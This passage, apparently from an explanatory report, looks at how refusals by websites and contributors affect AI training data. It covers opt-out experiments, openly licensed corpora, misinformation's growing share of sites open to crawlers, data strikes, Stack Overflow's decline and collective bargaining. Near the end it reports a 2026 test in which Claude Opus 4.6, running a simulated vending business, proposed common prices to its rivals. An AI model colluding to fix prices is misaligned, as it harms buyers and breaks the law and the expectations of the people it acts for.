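Fan's team tested whether those pages are better. They made a second version of FineWeb-Edu that left out every site whose robots.txt barred all crawlers or any of 11 named ones, then trained one model on each version. Both models had the same design, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and each trained on 100 billion tokens.

To study specialist knowledge, the team continued training a model that had been trained only on permitted pages, once with the sites from one field that had refused permission and once without them.

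| Test | With refused sites | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Questions about *New York Times* articles | 28.9 | 27.5 |
| Medical research questions (refused medical sites only) | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| Health and science claims (refused medical sites only) | 46.9 | 44.5 |

In the first result, the permitted version's small overall lead comes entirely from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The permitted version scored 57.5 on it and the full version scored 52.2. On the other nine tests, the full version leads by an average of 0.3 points. Both leads are small enough to be chance, so the result doesn't mean that refusals improve a model.

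The medical gap is more convincing because adding refused news or mathematics sites barely changed the medical scores. However, the gap was clear only after much longer training, on 1.7 trillion tokens. The refused medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, against 1 billion from the news sites, so the difference may partly reflect how much text the team put back. The models trained without refused pages were also worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at rejecting facts altered to mislead them.

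Removing another 1,158 news publishers made surprisingly little difference. It cut the corpus by about 4%, and the general average was 42.6. This is partly because other sites republish the news. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. After the team removed the refusing sites, including the newspaper's own, the figure was still 0.267%, about three-quarters of the original share.

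The experiment may understate the effect of refusals for three reasons. First, both models trained on the same number of tokens, taken from corpora that held far more, so neither ran short of text. The results therefore show the effect of changing the mix of text, but not of reducing the total. Second, FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, so even the "full" version lacked pages from sites that already barred CCBot when it visited. Third, models of this size retain few details. A model hundreds of times larger could learn more from the missing articles and so lose more without them.

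### Models built only on permitted text

Fan's team allowed the use of text if its owner had not stated a restriction. A stricter rule is to use only text whose owner has expressly allowed reuse, or whose copyright has expired. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including court decisions, patents, old books, scientific papers, software code and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They also transcribed more than 470,000 hours of openly licensed YouTube videos.

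The team had to reject some collections because the person who attached the free licence didn't own the text. For ordinary web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons licences, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. Many pages mentioned a free licence only because they contained one freely licensed picture.

The researchers compared the quality of the Common Pile with that of other corpora by training small models of the same design on 28 billion tokens from each. FineWeb, an ordinary web corpus, gave the best results on most tests. The Common Pile did better on school science and academic knowledge, and clearly worse on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues point out that openly licensed text contains few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports, and that one of the common-sense tests depends heavily on those subjects. The Common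 Pile lacks pages like the plumber's answer about the radiator valve.

They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests. The second, trained on 2 trillion, was competitive with Llama 2. Both scored lower on most tests than Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens.

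That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking permission, because Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as many tokens as the larger Comma model. But the Common Pile couldn't easily have supplied enough text for that much training. At 4 bytes per token, it holds about 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering, so a developer would have to repeat all of it about 19 times to match Qwen3's 36 trillion. The larger Comma model already repeated some sources up to 16 times, which probably reduced what it gained from them.

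An opt-out rule can leave a large amount of text for training. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus, released in September 2025, applied recent robots.txt refusals to older crawls and still trained on 15 trillion tokens. Apertus was competitive with other models whose data and methods are fully public, though well behind the best commercial models. The commercial models also had more computing power and private data, so the gap is an upper limit on how much respecting refusals reduced Apertus's performance.

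A general model can therefore do without the sites that have refused so far. Doing without every site that hasn't expressly agreed is much harder, mostly because that also excludes pages whose owners have never stated a preference.

### Which sites remain

Some kinds of site refuse AI crawlers more often than others. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites that regularly publish false claims, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

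Suppose a developer builds a corpus from all the working sites in the study and drops every one that bars an AI crawler:

| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites | Misinformation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working sites | 3,299 | 672 | 16.9% |
| Sites that bar an AI crawler | 1,908 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Sites that remain | 1,391 | 627 | 31.1% |

Misinformation's share of the sites nearly doubles. If the developer honours only the rules for GPTBot, that share still rises to about 28%. The gap between how many reputable sites and how many misinformation sites bar an AI crawler has also widened. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the proportion rose from 23% to nearly 60% among reputable sites and from 4.6% to 9.2% among misinformation sites.

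These shares come from a list of mostly English-language news sources, so they may not hold for the web as a whole. They also count every site equally, regardless of how many articles it has. Some sites also block crawlers at the server. When the researchers sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites rejected them this way. A crawler that ignored robots.txt but couldn't get past these blocks would therefore lose about the same share of each group.

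A developer can correct the mix by removing known misinformation sites or giving them less weight. The usual quality filters may not be enough, since a false article can be fluent and well organised. Fan's results suggest the problem is real but modest. Removing the refusing sites slightly reduced the shares of news and science in the corpus and increased the share of personal blogs. The weaker performance on altered facts fits that change, though the experiment can't show which missing pages caused it.

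Restrictions can matter more in languages with less text on the web. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that percentage also applied to tokens, fewer than 7 trillion of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens would be in Chinese. Shoptet's default for Czech web shops is probably no great loss to developers, but a similar default at a company that hosts blogs or local newspapers could remove much of the best text in a language with little web content.

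Refusals should also make training data older, since they block only future crawls. Fan's tests didn't detect this effect. A model that trained further on refused news scored 64.6 on questions drawn from Reuters articles, compared with 65.1 for a model that didn't. But most refusals were less than two years old at the time, and republished news filled some of the gaps. Developers can also let a chatbot search for recent facts, which Epoch AI expects to reduce the value of collecting them for training. A newspaper's power to refuse would then matter more for these live searches than for training copies.

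### What developers use instead

The easiest substitute for new text is better use of the text a developer already has. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's best public corpus, using each year's best public training method. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, while better models cut it 3.7-fold. Some of the gains from data came from wider collection, and those would be at risk if sites closed to crawlers. But a developer with a large archive can still improve how it extracts and filters that text without asking anyone for permission.

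Training on the same text more than once also helps. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating text and adding software code made up for the loss of as much as 75% of the original text, though each repetition adds less than the one before.

Synthetic data is material that a model generates for training. It works best when software can check the result. For example, a developer can give a model a programming problem, let it try many solutions, and train on those that pass the tests. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens for its R1 model. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day for users in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

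Synthetic data weakens a site's refusal to allow training because the model that generates the data may have already learned from the site's text. If a heating forum blocks every crawler today, a model trained on its threads in 2021 can still write new exercises about radiators, but it can't report a fault in a boiler that went on sale last month. Training repeatedly on models' own output also carries a risk called model collapse. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) explains that rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear first, and the output drifts towards the average. The experiments behind this warning, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, concern indiscriminate use of generated text. A developer runs less risk if it checks the output and keeps adding human writing, so it still needs a supply of that writing.

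Developers can also pay specialists for training data. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场* that investors valued Snorkel AI, an American company that sells ready-made training data, at more than $3.5 billion after its revenue grew 18-fold in a year. One of its projects shows how a few experts can replace a lot of collected text. Specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center wrote eight rules for sorting patients' records and refined the process using 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified HER2-positive cancer with 93% accuracy.

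The cost of hiring experts to write replacement content limits what a site can charge for its own. Suppose a developer can pay plumbers $10 for each new answer. Replacing all 50,000 pages of the home-repair forum would cost $500,000, but the developer may need to replace only the best 2,000, which would cost $20,000. The plumbers who are paid may not be the ones who wrote the original answers.

Users supply another substitute when they talk to chatbots. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe this as an implicit exchange, in which a company offers a free or cheap service under terms that let it train on what people type. Someone with a stuck valve may describe the problem to a chatbot, try its advice and report that the valve now turns. That information would once have appeared in a forum thread. Now the company gets it directly from the user, so the forum cannot withhold it.

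Books replace some of the long, edited prose that publishers refuse to supply. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade report from July 2026, describes AI companies ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time and booksellers whose sales had grown fivefold within months. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, authors can't prevent this by refusing a licence. Old books are of little use to a developer that needs current news or answers to practical questions.

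No single substitute can replace all restricted web content. Synthetic data works best where software can check the answers, experts where a developer knows what to ask, and books where the information doesn't need to be recent. Fresh reporting and first-hand accounts of unexpected experiences are the hardest to replace, so refusals hurt developers most when they cover this material.

### Less new writing in public

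Chatbots may reduce the supply of public text even where nobody refuses to let their work be used for training. The clearest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared activity there with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was less useful. The comparison accounts for changes that affected all such sites at once. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

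Experienced users posted less too, not just beginners. If only the worst posts had disappeared, one would expect the average votes for new posts to rise, but they didn't. Stack Overflow has continued to shrink, and by the end of 2025 it was receiving fewer than a tenth as many new questions a month as before ChatGPT. That later fall is weaker evidence of chatbots' effect, because the site had been losing activity beforehand and people in the comparison countries had gained access to chatbots.

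Programming may also be an extreme case. Early chatbots were good at it, and a programmer can test an answer in seconds, whereas someone with a leaking boiler has more reason to want a plumber's opinion. A fall in posting on Stack Overflow doesn't establish that people write less on the web as a whole.

The AI Downside cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. That share could rise because people write less, because machines write more, or because people use AI to edit their own work. Counting web pages wouldn't show which of these is happening, but in each case developers have to filter more to find new human text.

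The loss of public questions affects open projects more than large AI companies. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, publishes its posts under a free licence, and the Common Pile relies on them. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, OpenAI may keep the conversation, but nobody else can download it.

### Who can afford the data

If developers have to pay for data, the richest would probably gain an advantage. A licence costs roughly the same for a product with a billion users as for a research model with a hundred. For example, licensing $50 million of content a year would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $5 billion on training, but would use up the whole budget of a start-up that has $50 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that a relatively small group of buyers and sellers made the 78 deals they mapped. They also cite research concluding that differences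 between datasets create barriers to entry and concentrate market power.

The usual reply is that a newspaper that sells OpenAI a non-exclusive licence can also sell one to a newcomer. Free datasets also limit prices. Fan's experiment supports this reply, because an academic team respected every refusal it could identify and lost almost no performance on general tests. For a newcomer building a general model, computing power is probably the greater obstacle. Kandpal's team had enough permitted text to match older models of the same size, but a far smaller computing budget than Qwen3's.

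The reply is weaker for data that no free corpus contains. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate that AI models use less than 0.01% of the world's data, with most of the rest in company databases and behind logins. A newcomer can't buy a licence if the owner sells only to large customers or is an AI company. Google and Meta have years of material from their own services, and OpenAI has its users' conversations. This data gives them an advantage they would keep even if every publisher charged newcomers a fair price.

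A university team that obeys robots.txt loses pages that a company ignoring it collects, and the team has no money to license them. Archives reduce this loss for old text, because a student can download the same Common Crawl files as Google. They help less each year with new text, as more of the best sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot.

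## What bargaining power contributors have

AI developers have so far lost little text to refusals by whole websites. They lose almost nothing when one contributor refuses, because a model trained on billions of documents learns nearly as much without any one of them. Contributors have more power if they act together, if they write what nobody else can supply, or if someone needs their consent or labour.

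### Why one document is worth so little

Suppose a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word, is proportional to D^−0.1, where D is the amount of training text. Removing a fraction f of the text then multiplies the loss by (1 − f)^−0.1:

| Text removed | Calculation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One document in a million | 0.999999^−0.1 | One part in ten million |
| 30% of the text | 0.7^−0.1 | 3.6% |
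| 90% of the text | 0.1^−0.1 | 26% |

Suppose a developer would pay $100 million to avoid each 1% rise in loss, and trains on 3.15 billion documents, the number the final Olmo 3 mix drew on. One document would be worth 32 cents to that developer. If the owners of 30% of the documents refused together, they would cost the developer about $363 million, or 38 cents per withheld document.

Acting together therefore adds little to each document's value in this example. It helps mainly because a developer will negotiate over $363 million, but not over 32 cents.

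The calculation assumes that texts are interchangeable, so that losing any 30% does the same damage. That assumption is reasonable for the plumber's answer about the radiator valve, since thousands of other people can explain the same repair, but not for a manual written by the only technicians who still service a discontinued boiler. Without that manual, a model's answers about the boiler might be useless, even though its average loss would hardly change.

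Jurcys and Fenwick, who want software agents to bargain for creators, accept that a single work in a huge training corpus is often worth close to nothing. They expect bargaining to work better where a buyer cares about how recent, well documented or exclusive the material is. Three groups of contributors can benefit from this:

- Sole sources, such as the boiler technicians or the only reporter at a council meeting, can withhold facts that a developer can't get elsewhere.
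- Journalists who cover today's news can stop supplying tomorrow's.
- Experts can refuse to answer questions that few other people understand.

Contributors' advantage can be brief, because once a council story is public, other sites can repeat the facts. An expert also can't charge much more than the next-best expert would.

### Data strikes and gifts to competitors

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power that people have over technology companies whose products depend on their data. People can use this power by withholding or deleting data (a data strike), supplying misleading data (data poisoning), or giving their data to a competitor (conscious data contribution).

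In the best-known test of a data strike, *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen strikers, retrained the recommender and counted how many of the films that people liked still ranked near the top of their lists. The share was 77.4% with everyone's data and 76.7% with 30% of users on strike.

That small drop erased half the benefit of personal recommendations, because a list ranked only by each film's average rating would have done just 1.4 percentage points worse than the full system. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of a method introduced in 1999. A boycott, in which 30% of users left altogether, did far more damage, cutting the figure to 53.9%.

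Strikes had less effect on a recommender trained on a larger dataset. With 20 million ratings, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation. Much of that loss fell on the strikers, who got generic recommendations because the system no longer had data on their tastes. For everyone else, the strike removed only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% on the smaller dataset.

The 4.2% figure is the better guide to how much writers could affect a chatbot. A plumber who stops posting can still get the same answers from ChatGPT as anyone else, so a strike can only work by limiting what the model learns. The simulation also assumed that strikers could delete their old ratings and that the company would retrain its model. Web writers can seldom withdraw their past work or force retraining, because copies are already in archives and finished models.

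Smaller groups can do concentrated damage. When half the horror fans in the simulation went on strike, the recommender worsened about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for other users. Similarly, a few hundred specialists might weaken a model's answers in their own field without affecting its general performance. Recruiting a large part of the public would be much harder. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* calculated that 30% of Netflix's users was about 55 million people.

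Helping a competitor takes fewer people. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small rival with almost none. They tested two recommendation tasks, one image classification task and one task of detecting abusive comments. When 20% of users gave the rival their data, it closed at least 80% of the gap between a minimal baseline and the large company's performance on every task. In some cases, 5% of users were enough to close half the gap.

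The two tactics differ in effect because additional data has diminishing returns. Losing a fifth of its data barely affects the large company, but receiving that data helps the small one a great deal. Users can give their data to the small company without leaving the large one, because both can hold the same data.

A competing AI developer can usually copy public web pages already, but it lacks computing power. Contributors would make more difference by giving a competitor material that isn't public, such as their conversations with chatbots. A group of plumbers, for example, could export theirs and offer them to an open project that has no users of its own.

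### Images altered to resist training

Artists have tried to make their work harder for AI models to learn from. Glaze, the best-known tool, makes small changes to a picture's pixels before the artist posts it. It picks a style from an artist whose work is out of copyright, and the changes make an image model process the picture as closer to that style. The picture looks almost the same to people, but a model trained on it should produce poor imitations of the artist who posted it.

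Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. For each of ten artists, they tried to remove the protection from 18 protected pictures with ordinary software, then trained an image generator on the results. One removal method adds a little random noise to a picture, then runs it through a program that sharpens and enlarges images. People compared the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected art, and the researchers concluded that a forger could easily bypass all three tools.

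Glaze's developers responded with a new version that resists the specific attacks in the study. But artists can't update copies that forgers have already downloaded, and forgers can keep those copies until there is a better way to remove the protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a December 2025 paper, notes that Glaze can still badly distort imitations and keeps some of its effect after compression and moderate resizing. It also cites evidence that Glaze's changes follow recurring patterns, which software can learn to remove.

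These tools can still deter a careless copier, but they give artists little bargaining power. They also protect against a narrower threat than general training. The studies cover someone who deliberately trains a generator to imitate one artist, not a developer who trains on billions of pictures and would lose little by going without a few thousand.

### The Stack Overflow protest

Stack Overflow shows how little control contributors have once a platform holds their work. Its users had written more than 24 million questions, along with the answers, without pay. As chatbots drew programmers away, the company assigned 40 people to build its own AI products and then sold AI developers access to the archive. It signed deals with Google and OpenAI. The OpenAI deal was announced on 6 May 2024, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Stack Overflow Could Suspend your Account*, and would give OpenAI the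 posts through a paid channel called OverflowAPI.

Many Stack Overflow users objected that nobody had asked them about the site's partnership with OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. Some began deleting or overwriting their answers. The site doesn't let people delete questions that have accepted answers and many votes, so Ben, a designer at Epic Games, replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals and suspended him for a week. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reports that the site also banned other users who removed or edited their posts.

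Vumetric's *Stack Overflow suspends user for editing posts in OpenAI protest* (2024) quotes an email in which Stack Overflow's moderators said that posts become "part of the collective efforts of others". Under the company's terms of service, contributions are also "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, recalled in ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* that he had told users deleting posts was "not acceptable behavior".

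The moderators had good reason to oppose deletion. Losing an answer would have hurt every programmer who later hit the same error, and OpenAI could probably have found an older copy. The posts' free licence also lets anyone reuse them with credit. But the company still sold access to those posts, and it gave the people who wrote them no say in the sale.

Since then, far more people have stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow than any protest could have persuaded to stop. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) reports 1,304 new questions in July 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014. It attributes the decline to AI tools and to years of strict moderation that drove newcomers away. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community says the site's knowledge hasn't disappeared, but people now reach it differently.

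This decline has deprived AI developers of more new public answers than a data strike would, but it hasn't given contributors any bargaining power, because nobody organised it, nobody is making demands, and nobody can offer to end it in return for payment. The company still has the archive to sell. In October 2026, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) carried an advertisement for "Stack Data Licensing", which offers AI developers "decades of verified, technical knowledge".

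### Wikipedia's free licence and paid feed

Wikipedia's editors deliberately gave up the power to withdraw their work. They publish under a free licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the articles, provided they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. An editor can't cancel that permission later, and neither can the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site.

Wikipedia is harder for developers to replace than almost any other site, but this gives its contributors little bargaining power because they have already agreed, under its licence, never to refuse reuse. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent and colleagues cite an experiment in which Google's search became much less effective when researchers removed links to Wikipedia from the results. They also consider a campaign to keep Wikipedia's content from technology companies highly unlikely, partly because of the licence.

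The Wikimedia Foundation can charge companies for convenient access to Wikipedia's articles, even though the articles themselves are free. Since 2021, it has run Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells a fast, reliable feed of the articles in a form that companies' software can easily process. Google was one of the first customers. A company that doesn't want to pay can download the articles or crawl the site, so the foundation can't charge much more than the company would spend on doing the work itself.

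The income helps pay for Wikipedia's servers and staff, and editors get no share. Many would probably not want one, since they chose to write for a free encyclopedia. Their remaining power is to stop editing, which would gradually make the feed less useful but would also hurt readers.

### How platform terms move the bargaining

A contributor's best chance to bargain would be just before handing over the work, but on most platforms users click "I agree" on terms they can't negotiate. Someone signing up to ask about a radiator valve, for example, doesn't know that the answers may one day be valuable to an AI company. The terms give the platform a broad licence, so it can sell access to the content years later without asking again.

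Jia and colleagues describe asymmetric bargaining power in data deals. Of the 73 deals they examined, only six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the content. Only one of those six has a published sum, $2,500. The published sums for the deals that don't mention sharing total $677.3 million.

The split is less certain than those figures suggest, because a deal that doesn't mention a share may still include one, and the sample leans towards large American and English-language agreements. But even at the higher rate Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found, 7 deals in 24, most creators get no share, including News Corp's journalists and the researchers who write for Wiley.

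Changing platforms does little to help contributors who face unfair terms. A forum user who moves to another site loses an audience and a reputation, and the new site probably has similar terms. The user's old posts also remain on the original site under the licence that applied there.

### Unions and collective licences

Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* have done better than most contributors, receiving 25% of its AI licensing income. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this share to union leverage. French law also helps by entitling journalists to a fair part of what publishers earn from their special right over press articles. If the paper earned €4 million a year from AI licences and split the journalists' share equally among 500 eligible journalists, each would receive €2,000 a year.

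A newspaper union has bargaining power that forum users lack, because its members can stop work and the newspaper needs them to write the next edition whether or not an AI company wants it. The wording of the union's agreement also matters, since a clause that shared only cash would miss payments in kind, such as News Corp's credits from OpenAI, and one limited to employees would leave out freelancers.

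Self-employed authors and musicians can join a society that sells a voluntary collective licence and divides the money among its members. In 2024, the Copyright Clearance Center, an American agency that sells copying licences to businesses, extended its annual licence to cover the use of works in companies' internal AI systems. In September 2025, the Swedish music society STIM introduced a licence for training AI on its members' songs.

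Unlike a compulsory licence, a voluntary one lets members stay out, but it permits a developer to use only the work of members who take part. It therefore suits music and publishing, where societies already represent many of the copyright owners.

The results of what contributors have tried differ widely:

| What contributors did | What they could withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit moderators closed their forums in 2023 | Their forums, until Reddit threatened to replace them | Reddit kept its API price |
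| Stack Overflow users deleted or overwrote answers | Nothing, because the site restored the posts | Suspensions |
| Artists altered their images | A clean copy, until someone removed the changes | No reliable protection |
| Authors sued Anthropic as a class | Their agreement to settle a strong legal claim | $1.5 billion, shared with publishers |
| HarperCollins authors decided book by book | Their consent, which the publisher had agreed to seek | $2,500 for each book they licensed |
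| *Le Monde*'s journalists bargained through unions | Future work | 25% of AI licensing income |

Contributors got money when someone needed their consent, their labour or an end to their lawsuit. Anger alone didn't change the terms if the platform already had all the permission it wanted.

### Proposals for bargaining together

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want writers, researchers and ordinary users to form organisations that negotiate with AI companies for them. They argue that prices in a competitive market tend to fall towards the cost of producing one more unit, which for a text is almost nothing. Writers have earned a living anyway because copyright, secrecy and the effort of extracting useful information from text kept prices up. In their view, AI removes much of that effort, so its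 benefits go to whoever can process the most information.

A bargaining organisation would give contributors back some of the control they have lost. It could negotiate payment, limits on how a developer uses the data, and a duty to report that use. Its members would also have to block the other ways developers can get the same text for free.

A simple example shows why joining matters even for people whose work is easy to replace. Suppose two forums have nearly identical answers, and either one would improve a developer's model by $10,000. Having both adds nothing more:

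| How the forums sell | What the developer loses if talks with one forum fail | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | Nothing, because it can buy from the other | Each undercuts the other, and the price falls towards zero |
| Together | $10,000 | A price between zero and $10,000 |

Jia and colleagues suggest dividing the money by Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Here, the first forum to join adds $10,000 and the second adds nothing, so each forum's average is $5,000, which is its share of the payment. To estimate such contributions before a sale, a developer could train small models on samples of the data and measure the improvement. Doing this for millions of contributors is still an unsolved problem.

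Dai and colleagues give a reason developers, too, might want creators to be paid properly. In their model, a good AI system encourages people to rely on it when they write, which makes their work more alike. The next system then learns less from that work, even if the developer keeps buying new human writing. They propose an intermediary that would pay each creator a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on effort. They acknowledge that a real intermediary might pursue its own interests instead of its members'.

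A data co-op could help its members put pressure on companies as well as sell their data. Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022), in *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, describe one that helps users withdraw their attention from companies they object to. The co-op labels websites, and a program on the user's computer uses the labels to reorder search results. Such a co-op could steer readers away from sites that sell their users' posts. Losing those readers might hurt a platform more than losing the posts.

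The software agents that Jurcys and Fenwick propose could charge AI companies one fee for training on a novel and another for summarising it. But automatic bargaining can fail for trivial reasons. For example, a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals will never reach a deal with a buyer's agent that leaves after two. Agents may also learn to fix prices. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business and proposed common prices to its rivals. Even if agents could make deals cheaply, the plumber's content would still be worth very little.

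### What stands in the way

Collective bargaining works only if it includes nearly all the sources that are good substitutes for one another. If nine of ten similar forums together ask for $100,000, the tenth can win the whole sale by offering its answers for $20,000. It benefits from the others' refusal to sell for less without losing any sales itself. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes that research on collective action over data has found the same temptation to free-ride. Even if all ten forums join, the buyer can turn to paid experts or synthetic data, which limits the price they can charge.

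When work is hard to replace, the risk is that a single contributor has too much bargaining power. A developer that wants a complete collection of a poet's letters may need permission from six heirs, and the last to sign can demand the most. Groups of contributors may also get in one another's way, for example when some forum users want money for their posts and others want theirs kept out of AI training. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) warns that groups with different aims can interact unexpectedly when they try to influence the same system.

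Even a successful negotiation may bring each contributor very little money. If Reddit divided the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays among 100 million users, each would get 60 cents. The money would be better spent on things contributors share, such as moderation, legal advice or keeping an old forum online. Contributors might also value terms that a developer could easily meet, such as linking to their answers and promptly removing posts they delete.

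Antitrust law is another obstacle in the United States. Employees may bargain through a union, but independent sellers can break the law by agreeing on a price or agreeing not to sell. Most forum users and freelance writers aren't employees of the platforms they write for. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want competition authorities to say which joint ventures are legal and, if necessary, create a safe harbour for them. The safe harbour would have to be narrow. If it covered every owner of content, the largest publishers could use it to fix prices, and small AI developers would suffer more than OpenAI or Google.

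The public also benefits when knowledge stays open. A programmer with an error message, a student using an archive and a start-up training its first model are all worse off when contributors restrict or delete their work. A bargaining organisation could limit that harm by charging AI companies for fast feeds and live answers while leaving the pages free to read and archive. It would earn less than it might by threatening to withhold everything, but its members could keep helping the people they wrote for.
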